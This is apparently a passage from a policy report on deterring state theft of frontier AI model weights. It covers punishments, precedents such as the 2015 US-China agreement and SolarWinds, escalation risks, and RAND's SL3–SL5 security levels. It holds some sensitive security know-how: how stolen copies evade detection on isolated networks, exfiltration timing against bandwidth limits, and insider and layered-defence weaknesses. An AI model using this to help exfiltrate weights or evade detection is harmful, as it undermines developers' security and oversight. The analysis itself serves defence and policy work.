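Faster expiry of tools can still protect a laboratory by making the theft less likely to succeed. Suppose an operation needs five tools to survive six months of preparation. If each tool has a 98% chance of still working after a year, the chance that all five survive the preparation is about 95%. If each has a 50% chance, it is 18%. The state would then need to replace tools during the operation or finish it faster, and AI might help with both. Faster expiry helps a laboratory more if it installs fixes the day they appear than if it takes a month.

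How quickly tools expire also depends on whether attackers and defenders find the same flaws. They probably will if they use similar models. If a state has a better model than the defenders, it could find flaws they miss, and tools built on those flaws would last longer. Stealing a model that a developer has withheld because of its cyber abilities could therefore lower the cost of the state's later operations, including the next theft. The $1.15 billion valuation of such a model did not include this benefit.

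## Diplomatic punishment and the risk of escalation

In the base case, punishment (D) costs the attacking state $2 billion if the victim catches and identifies it. D would have to exceed $18.6 billion to deter the theft. Governments can do that much harm to a rival, but they have rarely tried to over spying.

| Punishment | What it costs the thief | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Public exposure | Embarrassment, and tools that other victims can now recognise | The state can deny everything |
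| Indictments | The accused can't safely travel to countries that might extradite them | The state won't hand them over |
| Sanctions | Foreign banks and suppliers stop dealing with the people and companies on the list | An intelligence service has few foreign customers to lose |
| Export controls | Companies lose access to chips and software | The victim may already have cut off the most important goods |
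| Retaliation in kind | The victim breaks into the thief's networks | It probably does so already |
| Armed conflict | Potentially far more than any model is worth | The victim would suffer too |

Retaliation in kind would be especially weak if China stole weights. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, so American spies would find less worth stealing.

### Why governments put up with spying

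In 2015 the US government discovered that hackers had taken personal records of more than 20 million people from its Office of Personnel Management, many of them from security clearance applications. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, called China the leading suspect and said you had to "kind of salute" the Chinese for what they had done. He added that American spies wouldn't have hesitated given the same chance. The Obama administration never announced sanctions for the theft.

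Clapper's remark explains much of this tolerance. A government that punished every foreign spy it found would invite the same treatment of its own spies. Donald Trump has also acknowledged that the United States spies on China and suggested that it may be better at spying than China, according to HK01, a Hong Kong news site.

Victims also get used to being targets. Taiwan's security bureau counted 2.4 million intrusion attempts a day against government networks in 2024 and 2.63 million in 2025. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes meetings in Taiwan where people mentioned the 2024 figure without alarm. Most of the attempts were probably automated probes, so the counts are a poor measure of theft. But a government that sees millions of attempts a day is unlikely to treat one more intrusion as a crisis.

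American officials have tried to distinguish spying for national security, which the United States also does, from stealing to benefit companies. The weights of a general-purpose model could serve either purpose, since they could help an intelligence service break into networks and help a company sell coding software. A state that kept the stolen model inside its intelligence service could argue that it was doing the same kind of spying as the United States.

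### Finding a secret copy

A laboratory can discover a theft either when the weights leave its network or when a copy turns up somewhere else. A state can nearly eliminate the second possibility by running the model on an isolated network for its own analysts and hackers. The secret-phrase test that Banerjee describes works only if someone can send the phrase to the suspect model, and outsiders cannot reach a model on such a network.

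Even if outsiders can query a suspect model, its answers may not show whether it was stolen, because a stolen copy and a model distilled from the original would both answer much like the original. A Chinese company whose model resembles Claude could therefore attribute the resemblance to distillation. A response to the secret phrase is better evidence, because a distiller is unlikely to have sent the phrase to the original model by chance, although further training might weaken the response. Comparing the two sets of weights would provide stronger evidence still, but the thief would have to publish its copy or an American spy would have to obtain it.

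Attacks using the stolen model could also be hard to trace. In July 2026, according to Lee, attackers targeted Taiwanese government networks for four days with up to eight AI agents. They mapped 21 systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. Dream, the Israeli security company that described the attack, could not determine which model the attackers had used. If attackers run a private copy of a model, no developer can see their requests and warn the authorities, but open models already offer the same privacy.

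A state that hides a stolen model gets less value from it, because its companies can't openly sell it or build on it. Suppose secret use halves V to $5 billion and cuts the chance of detection from 50% to 20%. With D at $2 billion, secrecy barely changes the break-even chance of success, which is 9.2%, compared with 8.5% for open use.

A heavier punishment makes secrecy more attractive. If the punishment D is $18.6 billion, a state with a 50% chance of success gains nothing on average from trying to steal the weights and use them openly. If it plans to use them secretly, it still gains about $380 million on average, and D would have to reach $22.4 billion to deter it. A threat that fails to prevent the theft may therefore still limit what the thief can do with the weights, by pushing it to use them in secret.

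### The 2015 agreement on commercial theft

The best-documented attempt to deter cyber theft by punishment ended in an agreement between Barack Obama and Xi Jinping on 25 September 2015. In May 2014 the United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions for such theft, and by the end of August newspapers reported that his officials were preparing to use it against Chinese companies. Xi, who was due in Washington within weeks, sent his senior security official, Meng Jianzhu, ahead to negotiate.

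Both governments promised not to "conduct or knowingly support" cyber theft of trade secrets intended to give their companies a competitive advantage, but they did not promise to stop spying for other purposes. Stealing weights for military use would fall outside the agreement, and stealing them for AI research might too if the state called the research a matter of national security.

The most detailed public data on what happened next come from *Red Line Drawn*, a June 2016 report by the American security company FireEye. The report covered 72 groups that FireEye suspected of operating from China or otherwise supporting the Chinese state. FireEye counted 262 network compromises by these groups from early 2013 onwards, 182 of them in the United States and 80 in 25 other countries. The monthly number fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016.

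The agreement can't have started this decline, because FireEye dated the start to the middle of 2014, more than a year before the agreement. The indictments of May 2014 fit the timing better. But Xi was also fighting corruption in the army and bringing its units under tighter central control, which would have made it harder for officers to hack companies for private profit. FireEye credited a combination of Chinese military and political reform, public exposure of Chinese hacking and action by the US government. Its data can't separate their effects, because they all occurred at roughly the same time.

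Greater stealth is another possible explanation. FireEye could count only the intrusions it saw through its products and its investigations for clients, so its count would also have fallen if the groups had become better at hiding. But if FireEye's chance of seeing an intrusion had halved, the true number would still have fallen by about two-thirds. Stealth alone could explain the decline only if the groups had become about six times harder to detect in three years.

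The groups may also have needed fewer break-ins. In December 2018 the United States charged two members of the Chinese group APT10, which had broken into companies that manage other companies' computer systems. One such intrusion can give access to dozens of clients. A count of compromised networks can therefore fall while the amount stolen stays the same or grows.

FireEye's count also mixes commercial theft with other espionage. A group that switched from stealing turbine designs for a Chinese manufacturer to stealing defence plans would have obeyed the agreement without lowering the count.

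Commercial theft didn't stop permanently, whatever caused the decline. The US Trade Representative concluded in March 2018 that China was still supporting cyber theft from American companies, and repeated the finding that November. The office was justifying tariffs on Chinese goods, so it had a reason to make its case look strong. But Rob Joyce of the NSA also said in November 2018 that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement, and that its behaviour had worsened over the previous year.

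The tariffs may help explain the relapse. A threat works only while the government making it can still withhold the punishment, and by July 2018 Washington had begun imposing tariffs for many reasons, so China had less to lose by stealing. However, Joyce's account puts the start of the relapse in late 2017, and the timing is too close to show which came first.

If a threat of sanctions deterred a state from stealing for two years, an AI laboratory would benefit more than most victims of espionage. A jet engine design can stay valuable for decades, so delaying its theft by two years doesn't save much. A publicly sold AI model may lead open models by only six months, so the laboratory could release several models and see competitors overtake them before the threat lost its effect.

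Less encouragingly, FireEye described the operations that continued as fewer, more focused and still successful. The base-case rule predicts this, because a higher D first removes the thefts that were barely worth attempting. An agency that cut its operations from 60 to 10 would presumably keep the ten most valuable, and the weights of an unreleased frontier model could easily be among them.

### The response to SolarWinds

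The SolarWinds campaign resembles a theft of weights more closely than the thefts that led to the 2015 agreement do, because a top-tier state spent heavily on it and tried to keep it secret. FireEye discovered the campaign in December 2020, and four months later the Biden administration formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. The administration expelled ten Russian diplomats, imposed sanctions on six technology companies that supported Russian intelligence, and barred American banks from buying new Russian government bonds directly from the issuer. Some of this was punishment for election interference and other conduct, so it is unclear how much was a response to SolarWinds. Russia expelled ten American diplomats in return.

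The SVR's hackers carried on. Microsoft reported in October 2021 that since May the same group had been targeting companies that resell and manage cloud services. Microsoft had warned more than 140 of them and believed the hackers had got into as many as 14. In January 2024 it disclosed that the group had also read the email of some of Microsoft's senior leaders.

Washington was confident enough to name the agency responsible, so uncertainty about who did it can't explain this failure. The White House may have wanted to discourage reckless operations against thousands of companies at once, rather than spying in general, and later Russian operations may have been narrower as a result. But officials in Moscow who weighed the sanctions against the information from nine federal agencies could reasonably have decided that the operation was worth it.

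In 2015 China could avoid the sanctions by making a promise, just before a summit that both leaders wanted to go well. In 2021 Russia had already suffered the punishment when it decided what to do next, and the United States had not offered to lift it in return for a similarly limited concession.

### Sanctions, countermeasures and talks in 2026

Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* recommends an approach closer to that of 2015. The US Commerce Department would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax on its Entity List, so that sellers would need a licence, normally refused, to supply them with controlled American technology. If the companies continued distilling American models, the president would forbid American cloud providers to rent them computing power for training, and impose sanctions on the individuals responsible. A third phase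 would block the companies' property and their dealings with Americans, and threaten foreign cloud providers that continued to serve them. At each step, Washington would state what the companies had to do to reduce the pressure.

Some of these measures would suit a theft of weights even better than distillation. Adding a company to the Entity List requires only "reasonable cause to believe" that it has acted against US interests, a much lower standard than prosecutors had to meet in Linwei Ding's case. The law is also unclear on whether a model's outputs count as trade secrets, according to Just Security, but a closely guarded file of weights looks much more like a conventional trade secret.

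But sanctions on companies may not deter an intelligence service that uses the weights itself because, unlike a company, it doesn't need the United States for chips, investors or foreign customers. The threat is more likely to matter if the state plans to pass the weights to a company, which could lose more from sanctions than it gained from the weights.

The United States is also already using some of these punishments. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, has been on the Entity List since January 2025. Yet in September 2026 it had an open model that American government testers rated the most capable so far at cyber operations, according to the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee. Chinese technology companies have set up unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks of being listed, according to Just Security. The United States had a rule against this, but suspended it as part of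 its trade truce with China.

The House committees grouped some of their November recommendations under the heading "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction". Beijing had already threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on its accusations of distillation, and it has several ways to carry out the threat. According to Just Security, the most serious is controls on critical minerals, because the United States has almost no capacity to separate the heavy rare earths it needs.

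China has also made it riskier for companies to obey American sanctions. On 30 November three US government bodies warned that companies could have their assets seized under new Chinese regulations if they comply with American sanctions or export controls, and that the regulations could stop some of their staff from leaving the country, according to Sky News Arabia. Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'* reports that China's commerce ministry called the warning a smear and the regulations defensive. To reassure companies, the ministry cited a survey in which 92% of American companies in China were profitable. That figure also suggests how much those companies could lose in a series of reprisals.

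Punishment also hurts the country that imposes it, so a state considering theft may doubt that it would be punished. If the state thinks there is only a 30% chance that Washington will respond to a proven theft, D in the base case has to be $62 billion rather than $18.6 billion to deter it.

Events in the second half of 2026 give Beijing some reason for such doubts. On 26 August the US Justice Department seized the domains of a scanning platform and a relay network that a Chinese contractor had built. Lee writes that the contractor had been operating since May 2018, that its clients included China's Ministry of State Security and army, and that its targets included NASA and the US Senate. A month later Trump received Xi at the White House. The sanctions over the Ding case followed in October, and on 19 November the two leaders met again in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness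 in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes them holding hands and briefly hugging.

None of these cases involved frontier weights, and Washington might react very differently to losing something it considers central to national power. But a Chinese official trying to predict the reaction would have only these milder cases as precedents.

The AI dialogue between the United States and China gives both countries something to lose. They held the first session in September as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House expected another by November. Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said on 10 November that the talks should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our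 two systems". They would also cover the testing of new models and a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The arrangements still lacked detail at the end of November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Bessent also said that in Shenzhen the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of this in any written statement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither side has explained how anyone would check compliance. The Taiwanese newspaper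 United Daily News gave 27 November as the date of the next session, but it is unclear whether that session took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

Losing the dialogue would do China little harm, and none of the public descriptions of it mention theft. The related trade arrangements are worth more. The two governments plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. Assuming the cut averages ten percentage points, it would save at most $3 billion a year on Chinese exports. Losing one year of those savings would set D at $3 billion and raise the break-even chance of success in the base case to 11%. Losing five years would set D at $15 billion and raise the break-even chance to 41%, which still wouldn't deter a state with a 50% chance of success. The United States would lose a similar amount on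 its exports, so it might hesitate to cancel the deal.

### Whether theft could lead to conflict

A small risk of war could deter a theft more than any of these measures. Suppose that identifying the thief creates a 1% chance of a conflict that would cost the thief $1 trillion. This adds $10 billion to D and raises the break-even chance of success in the base case to 33.5%. If the chance of conflict is 1.7%, a state with a 50% chance of success no longer attempts the theft.

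Officials may not think this way. The grid that agencies use to compare risks makes it easy to ignore a 1% chance, and no publicly known case of cyber espionage has led to a war. The victim also can't easily threaten a conflict that would hurt it as much as it would hurt the thief. Anyone who thinks stealing weights is more dangerous than other espionage needs to explain why AI is different.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a state with sole control of AI far more capable than people could dominate every other state, and that a state that lost control of such AI could endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore have strong reasons to stop a state from building it. They could start by spying on the project and covertly corrupting its training runs, then move to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb its data centres.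 The paper argues that this threat is credible because data centres are large, fragile and hard to hide, and that a state that understands this won't try to build such a system. It calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Critics of the analogy include Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr at RAND, and the AI policy researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney. A nuclear attack is obvious, but a rival may not know how close an AI project is to a decisive advantage, or what would count as one. It might therefore strike too late, or strike a project that was never a threat. Sabotage might also delay the project by only a few months, and the victim could retaliate. Deterrence can work with some vagueness. The United States has long deterred an invasion of Taiwan without saying exactly what it would do, but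 both sides know what an invasion is. They have no equally clear idea of what counts as a bid for AI dominance.

Weight security can conflict with a state's need to know what its rival is building. If a laboratory protects its weights and insights so well that foreign spies learn nothing, the foreign government has to guess what the laboratory has built, and it may make a dangerous mistake. The laboratory could reduce this risk by letting outsiders learn what its models can do while keeping the weights secret. Exchanging methods for testing models, as Bessent proposes, might be a modest start.

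A state that stole its rival's best model would know exactly what the model could do, and would be less afraid of falling behind. It would then have less reason to sabotage the rival's data centres, at least until the next model appeared. On this view, the theft might make war slightly less likely.

But the victim would have more reason to escalate. It would have lost a lead it may have been counting on for its security, and it might respond by racing ahead with less testing or by attacking the computers that run the stolen copy. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes China stealing a leading American model and the US president authorising cyberattacks on the Chinese project in return. This is a plausible account of how a government might respond, but it isn't evidence that one would.

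The victim may also mistake theft for preparation for an attack. In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, Ben Buchanan argues that a state can't easily tell whether an intruder is gathering information or preparing an attack, because both begin with the same access. An intruder who can copy weights may well be able to alter them or disrupt a training run. A government that already expects its rival to sabotage its AI projects is likely to see an intrusion as the first step toward sabotage.

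Whether theft lowers or raises the risk of an attack therefore depends partly on whether the victim finds out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state that is behind has a 10% chance of sabotaging its rival, and that stealing the weights cuts this to 4%. In the base case, the victim detects and identifies the thief 25% of the time. If it responds with a serious attack in one in five of those cases, the total risk of an attack by either state is 9%, slightly below the 10% without the theft. If it responds that way in more than about one in four, the theft makes an attack more likely.

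Better detection raises the risk of escalation if it doesn't also stop the theft. If the laboratory raises the chances of detection and attribution to 80% each, but detects the theft only after the weights are gone, the victim identifies the thief 64% of the time and the total risk rises to about 17%. The prospect of discovery would deter some thefts, which would lower the risk. But an alarm that stops the copying avoids the problem, because the victim keeps its lead and has less to avenge.

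The fear behind much of this is that the first state to build a much more capable AI will have a permanent advantage. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that this expectation drives an all-out race and is itself a serious danger to the United States. AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces, so that it can avoid disaster whoever is ahead. Their strategy draws on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, and doesn't depend on winning the race or slowing it down.

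A country that could withstand a rival's lead in AI would have less reason to start a conflict over stolen weights, and a rival confident that it could withstand falling behind would have less reason to steal them. In the earlier example, a state that expected to lose $20 billion without the weights would attempt the theft even with a 5% chance of success. The same chance would be too low if the state came to believe that it could fall behind without that loss, even with no change in the laboratory's security. However, the United States can do little to give China that confidence. Making the US AI industry more resilient could even reduce China's confidence if Beijing saw it as preparation for a longer race.

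## How far stronger defence can lower the odds and raise the cost

A laboratory can make its weights harder to copy, but it can't decide how its government would respond to a theft. RAND's top three security levels describe the measures needed to defend against different attackers. SL3 covers criminals and insiders, SL4 covers standard state operations, and SL5 covers top-priority state operations. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

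### What SL3, SL4 and SL5 add

At SL3, RAND tells laboratories to assume that an attacker has unexpected access or tools, such as a job at the company or a zero-day. The laboratory keeps the weights on a few dedicated machines, and staff use the weights through simple programs that make them hard to copy. More than one person has to approve sensitive actions. The laboratory also checks its suppliers, including the maker of its air conditioners.

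At SL4, the company no longer relies on software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. Special hardware limits how fast data can leave. SL4 also includes confidential computing, in which a chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that the rest of the computer can't read. The company vets its investors and bars staff from bringing their own devices near the machines.

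At SL5, somebody supervises everyone who enters, and the company makes its own software and hardware or buys them from an extremely reliable supplier. The company has no way to recover a lost encryption key, because attackers could also use a recovery system to get in. If a critical system fails, engineers can't plug in an outside device to find the fault, even if customers have to wait.

The next table sorts some of these measures by their main effect on an attacker.

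| Level | Lower the chance of success | Raise the chance of detection | Mainly add expense |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Few machines with the weights; restricted programs for using them; joint approval | Manual review of sensitive activity; decoys that no honest user would touch | Very frequent software updates; checks on suppliers |
| SL4 | Isolated storage; hardware limits on outgoing data; confidential computing | Activity logs with hardware protection against tampering; integrity tests for staff | Audited hardware; shielding against simple electronic eavesdropping |
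| SL5 | Completely isolated network; mathematical checks of key hardware | Supervision of every visit; rigorous inspection of devices | Software and hardware from only the most trusted sources |

Most measures have more than one effect. Frequent updates, for example, also lower a state's chance of success if it has no replacement ready when a tool stops working.

### Why the odds matter more than the expense

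In the base case, each percentage point of the state's chance of success is worth $100 million to it, so making it pay $10 million for another exploit deters it only as much as lowering that chance by a tenth of a point.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force, calls for laboratories to put two encryption devices from different manufacturers on every link between sites, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. Suppose a state can already break the first device and would have to spend $10 million looking for a flaw in the second. The expense would hardly matter to the state, but if the search has only a 20% chance of finding a flaw, the second device cuts the chance of success through that route by four-fifths.

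Detection matters most when it comes early enough to stop the theft. If the laboratory detects every attempt, but only after the weights have gone, the state's expected cost in the base case rises by $650 million, equivalent to lowering its chance of success by 6.5 percentage points. If early detection instead lets the laboratory stop half of the attempts that would have succeeded, the chance of success falls from 50% to 25%, and the state's expected gain falls by $2.5 billion.

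### Slowing the copy

A limit on outgoing data gives defenders more time to detect a theft. Some experts RAND interviewed thought such limits were extremely useful and barely interfered with legitimate use, while others thought they were ineffective and interfered with it severely. The experts may have had different uses in mind, because a limit that leaves ample room for one kind of work can make another impossible.

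The next table assumes that the weights take up 2 terabytes and that a token of text takes up 4 bytes.

| Limit on outgoing data | Text the laboratory can send out each day | Time needed to copy the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte a second | 21.6 billion tokens | 23 days |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 2.2 billion tokens | 7.6 months |
| 10 kilobytes a second | 216 million tokens | 6.3 years |

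A thief who used the whole connection would crowd out legitimate traffic and probably attract attention, but using only a tenth of it to stay hidden would make the transfer take ten times as long.

Slow copying also protects the laboratory because models lose value quickly. At 100 kilobytes a second, copying the weights takes longer than the roughly six months open models take to catch up with a model on sale. If the laboratory has a 1% chance of noticing the copying each day, a thief who needs 23 days has a 79% chance of finishing unnoticed, but one who needs 7.6 months has only a 10% chance.

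Limiting how much data can leave a site works badly for a large public service. A site that sent customers a trillion tokens a day would send out 4 terabytes, twice the size of the weights. A limit high enough to allow that would let a thief copy the weights in half a day. Spreading the traffic over 100 sites would raise this to 50 days, but it would also give the thief 100 copies to target.

Thiergart and colleagues accept that their limit works only if the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave. They suggest keeping data-heavy work inside the protected area, removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers and sending out summaries instead of full results. These measures would help a laboratory that uses the model for its own research. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for a single simulated network attack. At 10 kilobytes a second, the laboratory could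 send out the full text of only two such attempts a day, but most of that text never needs to leave.

Weights also compress further than many people assumed, which weakens limits on outgoing data because a smaller file takes less time to copy.

### Layers and insiders

A limit on the network doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive. RAND warns that extra protection against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap in another, so a laboratory has to defend against hackers, intruders and its own staff at the same time.

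RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of getting through each layer. The last column adds a 5% chance that a single weakness lets the attacker past every layer.

| Layers | Chance of success if the layers are independent | Chance of success with a shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 29% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 11% |
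| 8 | 0.4% | 5.4% |

Going from four layers to eight cuts the attacker's chance of success by a factor of 16 if the layers are independent, but only by half if they share this weakness. A laboratory at SL5 might therefore gain more from finding the shared weakness than from adding a ninth layer.

The shared weakness could easily be a person. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on limiting it to the low tens, while others thought such a sharp cut was unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. If each person has a 0.5% chance of working for a foreign state, a group of 200 has a 63% chance of including at least one spy, compared with less than 10% for a group of 20.

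Joint approval reduces the risk further, because a spy can't approve a transfer alone. The chance of at least two spies is 26% in the larger group and about 0.5% in the smaller one, and they would still have to arrange to approve the same transfer. These figures are based on random recruitment, but a real intelligence service would target the people it needed.

Thiergart and colleagues require joint approval for critical operations on the weights, and at least two authorised people in the secure areas at all times. They also sort staff into five levels, with deeper background checks and closer monitoring at each successive level. But they doubt that a private company can vet people well enough to keep out a top-tier state's spies without government help, and they are unsure how much monitoring is feasible under the laws of US states such as California and Illinois.

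*Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, an early 2025 essay by former OpenAI policy researcher Brundage, argues that government security clearances wouldn't easily solve this because many of the people American laboratories depend on aren't citizens. A laboratory that required clearances for everyone could lose the researchers who gave it the lead it was trying to protect.

### Whether anyone can reach SL5

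RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, mainly because off-the-shelf products couldn't protect an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, and because developers would probably need help from the national security agencies. RAND left out measures that needed new research or might be impossible, but it warned that some of the remaining work could take years. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests five years of research and development.

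The task force behind the SL5 standard wants laboratories to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to implement it within six months of deciding to. Its March 2026 draft of the standard focuses on what takes longest to arrange, such as buildings and chips.

Under the draft, a laboratory would train and use its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. The machines with direct access to the weights would form separate enclaves within it, each in a single facility, and would run only code that had passed testing and been cryptographically signed. Researchers could work from an office in another city, but it would need radio shielding and interlocking doors at each entrance, could have almost no windows, and would have to ban wireless devices.

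The design suits a laboratory that is close to automating its own research, which the task force describes as a primary use case. In the earlier valuations, models close to automating research were also worth the most to a thief. The design doesn't suit a model sold to the public, because customers couldn't reach the network.

Several parts of the plan still don't work. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, some of the protection depends on the computer's main processor, and commercial chip makers don't claim to protect against physical attacks. New security features take years to develop, so laboratories have to persuade chip makers early to build them. Nobody can reliably detect training data or code that an attacker has planted to manipulate a model. Training one model across several sites might become impractical, because people would have to carry large files between enclaves on encrypted drives.

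By August 2026 RAND was more optimistic about a narrower task: building secure inference data centres, which would run trained models but not train them. The centres would use data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction, and mathematical proofs that the most critical parts behave as designed. RAND says that developers can build these centres today with proven technology, though it recommends starting with detailed designs and prototypes. RAND therefore has good reason to trust the components, but less evidence about how a complete data centre would withstand a real attack.

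In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026), Comer, who works at RAND, and Young outline a data centre meant to withstand a hostile state. Users would have to accept fixed software, no networking, few people on site and only intermittent availability. Comer and Young also concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside".

RAND's 2024 and 2026 assessments could both be right. A company that changes its software every day and serves customers around the clock can't use a data centre this secure for most of its work. And if the laboratory trains the model on a less secure network, a thief can copy the weights before they reach the secure site.

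A national programme could fill some of these gaps. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, published by the Washington think tank IFP, Nevo asks the White House to coordinate two to three years of work by defence, intelligence and research agencies. The agencies would develop more secure chips and software, help companies screen staff, and build small pilot data centres before full-scale ones. Every quarter, the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems with zero-days, physical break-ins and deception, and the systems' owners would have to fix the weaknesses these attacks exposed.

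Nevo wants the United States to have the option of SL5 without having to use it for every model. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* reports his view that even a Manhattan Project for AI would need SL5 only against a highly capable adversary with its own AI project, such as China.

Supporters of SL5 hope that a top-priority operation would have only a 10% to 20% chance of stealing the weights within two years. Sceptics reply that nobody can protect a file in daily use that well against a determined state, and that RAND's list omits some standard methods of spying. Nobody can test this directly, because a defence that survives friendly attackers might still fail against a state with tools those attackers lack.

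Their point about adoption is easier to check. They expect companies to reject the strictest requirements, adopt something weaker and treat it as equivalent. RAND's own summary of SL5 includes a "completely isolated network" but also a strict limit on that network's external connections. A company could honestly believe it had isolated its network while adding one exception after another. Regular attacks by outside testers would help expose this, provided the company had to act on the results.

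Brundage is more hopeful about weights than about other secrets. He points out that governments have kept nuclear weapons secure yet ready for use, and that companies protect cryptographic keys that the whole internet depends on. Neither comparison fits well. A laboratory has to load its weights onto many chips and use them constantly, whereas a nuclear weapon spends most of its time in storage. On the other hand, a thief can copy a key in an instant but would need much longer to copy terabytes of weights.

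He thinks good design could make stealing weights cost much more than recreating them. If it did, a state that could train an equivalent model soon enough would have no reason to steal one. For a model that costs $2 billion to train, the theft would have to cost well over $2 billion, more than twice RAND's ceiling for an OC5 operation. A state that lacks the chips to recreate the model doesn't have that alternative, so it might still find an expensive theft worthwhile.

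### What SL5 would cost

IFP's proposal puts the cost of full-scale SL5 facilities at "tens of billions". A cost of $50 billion, for example, would be about three-quarters of Anthropic's annual revenue. The industry as a whole could afford it much more easily. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* cites projections that the largest cloud companies' capital spending will pass $1 trillion by 2027, so $50 billion would be at most 5% of that. Much of the money would presumably go on chips and buildings that the laboratories wanted anyway, so the extra cost of security could be far smaller.

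A single company still has little reason to pay, because it would suffer only part of the harm from a theft. Nevo adds that it could fall behind competitors that spent less on security. He therefore wants the government to own the full-scale facilities.

Brundage sees slower research as the main drawback of stronger security. If fewer employees can use the weights directly, some can't contribute as easily, and if teams can't share ideas, fewer people look at each problem. He writes that no company is more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, and that slowing research by half would be "simply untenable".

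A laboratory with a three-month lead would lose it in six months if security measures halved its speed, and even a 10% slowdown would erase the lead in two and a half years. The laboratory would keep its lead over a domestic competitor that accepted the same restrictions, which is one argument for imposing them on every laboratory.

A government would also have to consider its lead over foreign rivals. In the earlier valuation, a Chinese laboratory gained six months by stealing an internal model that doubled its research speed. If security cuts the chance of that theft from 50% to 5%, it preserves an average of 2.7 months of the American lead. But if it also slows American research by 10% for two years, the lead shrinks by 2.4 months, only slightly less than the security preserves. If it slowed research by 12%, the lead would shrink more than it would with weaker protection.

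If the stolen model would instead give China 24 months, as in the fivefold case, the same security saves nearly 11 months, and even a 40% slowdown would be worthwhile. So SL5 makes most sense for a model that greatly speeds up AI research. These calculations cover only the race between the two countries, not any harm a stolen model might do. They also treat the slowdown as fixed, although Brundage expects shared research to make security cheaper and more convenient.

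Confidential computing is a good candidate for that research. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it would greatly improve weight security, but in 2024 it wasn't ready for everyday use. Irregular, a security company that has published a white paper on the subject with Anthropic, explains that a protected area of the computer can work with unencrypted weights without exposing them to the rest of the machine. An engineer could then repair or update the rest of the machine without gaining access to the weights, so stronger security would interfere less with ordinary work.

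### What developers have promised

Anthropic once made raising a state's costs an explicit goal. In an early version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, it said that at a security standard called ASL-3, states could not steal weights "without significant expense". It didn't say how much would count as significant. Most people would call $200 million significant, but a state in the base case spends that much on each attempt and still expects to gain $5 billion.

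Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 standard in May 2025. The standard had originally excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the change excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated ones, according to the company's version history (Anthropic, 2026). A foreign state's cheapest way to get the weights may be through an employee who works for it, so ASL-3 can't be relied on to make theft expensive for a state that has such an employee.

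Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates the company's own plans from its advice to the industry. In the version that took effect on 8 July, Anthropic says it will maintain ASL-3 protections or better. It also plans ambitious research into defending against the world's best-resourced attackers, which it had started by April. Anthropic includes security roughly equal to SL4 only in its industry-wide recommendations, which it says it can't commit to following alone.

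Under its old policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. It now argues that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because otherwise it might fall behind. The competitive pressure that Nevo and Brundage describe has thus weakened the commitments of a company that takes weight security unusually seriously.

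Even SL4 looks too weak for one of the threats Anthropic considers. Anthropic recommends SL4 for AI that can automate research, and says the developer should make a strong case that stealing the weights wouldn't make even teams backed by top-tier states much more dangerous. But a top-tier state could mount an OC5 operation, which RAND didn't design SL4 to stop. Thiergart and colleagues propose SL5 for the same kind of model.

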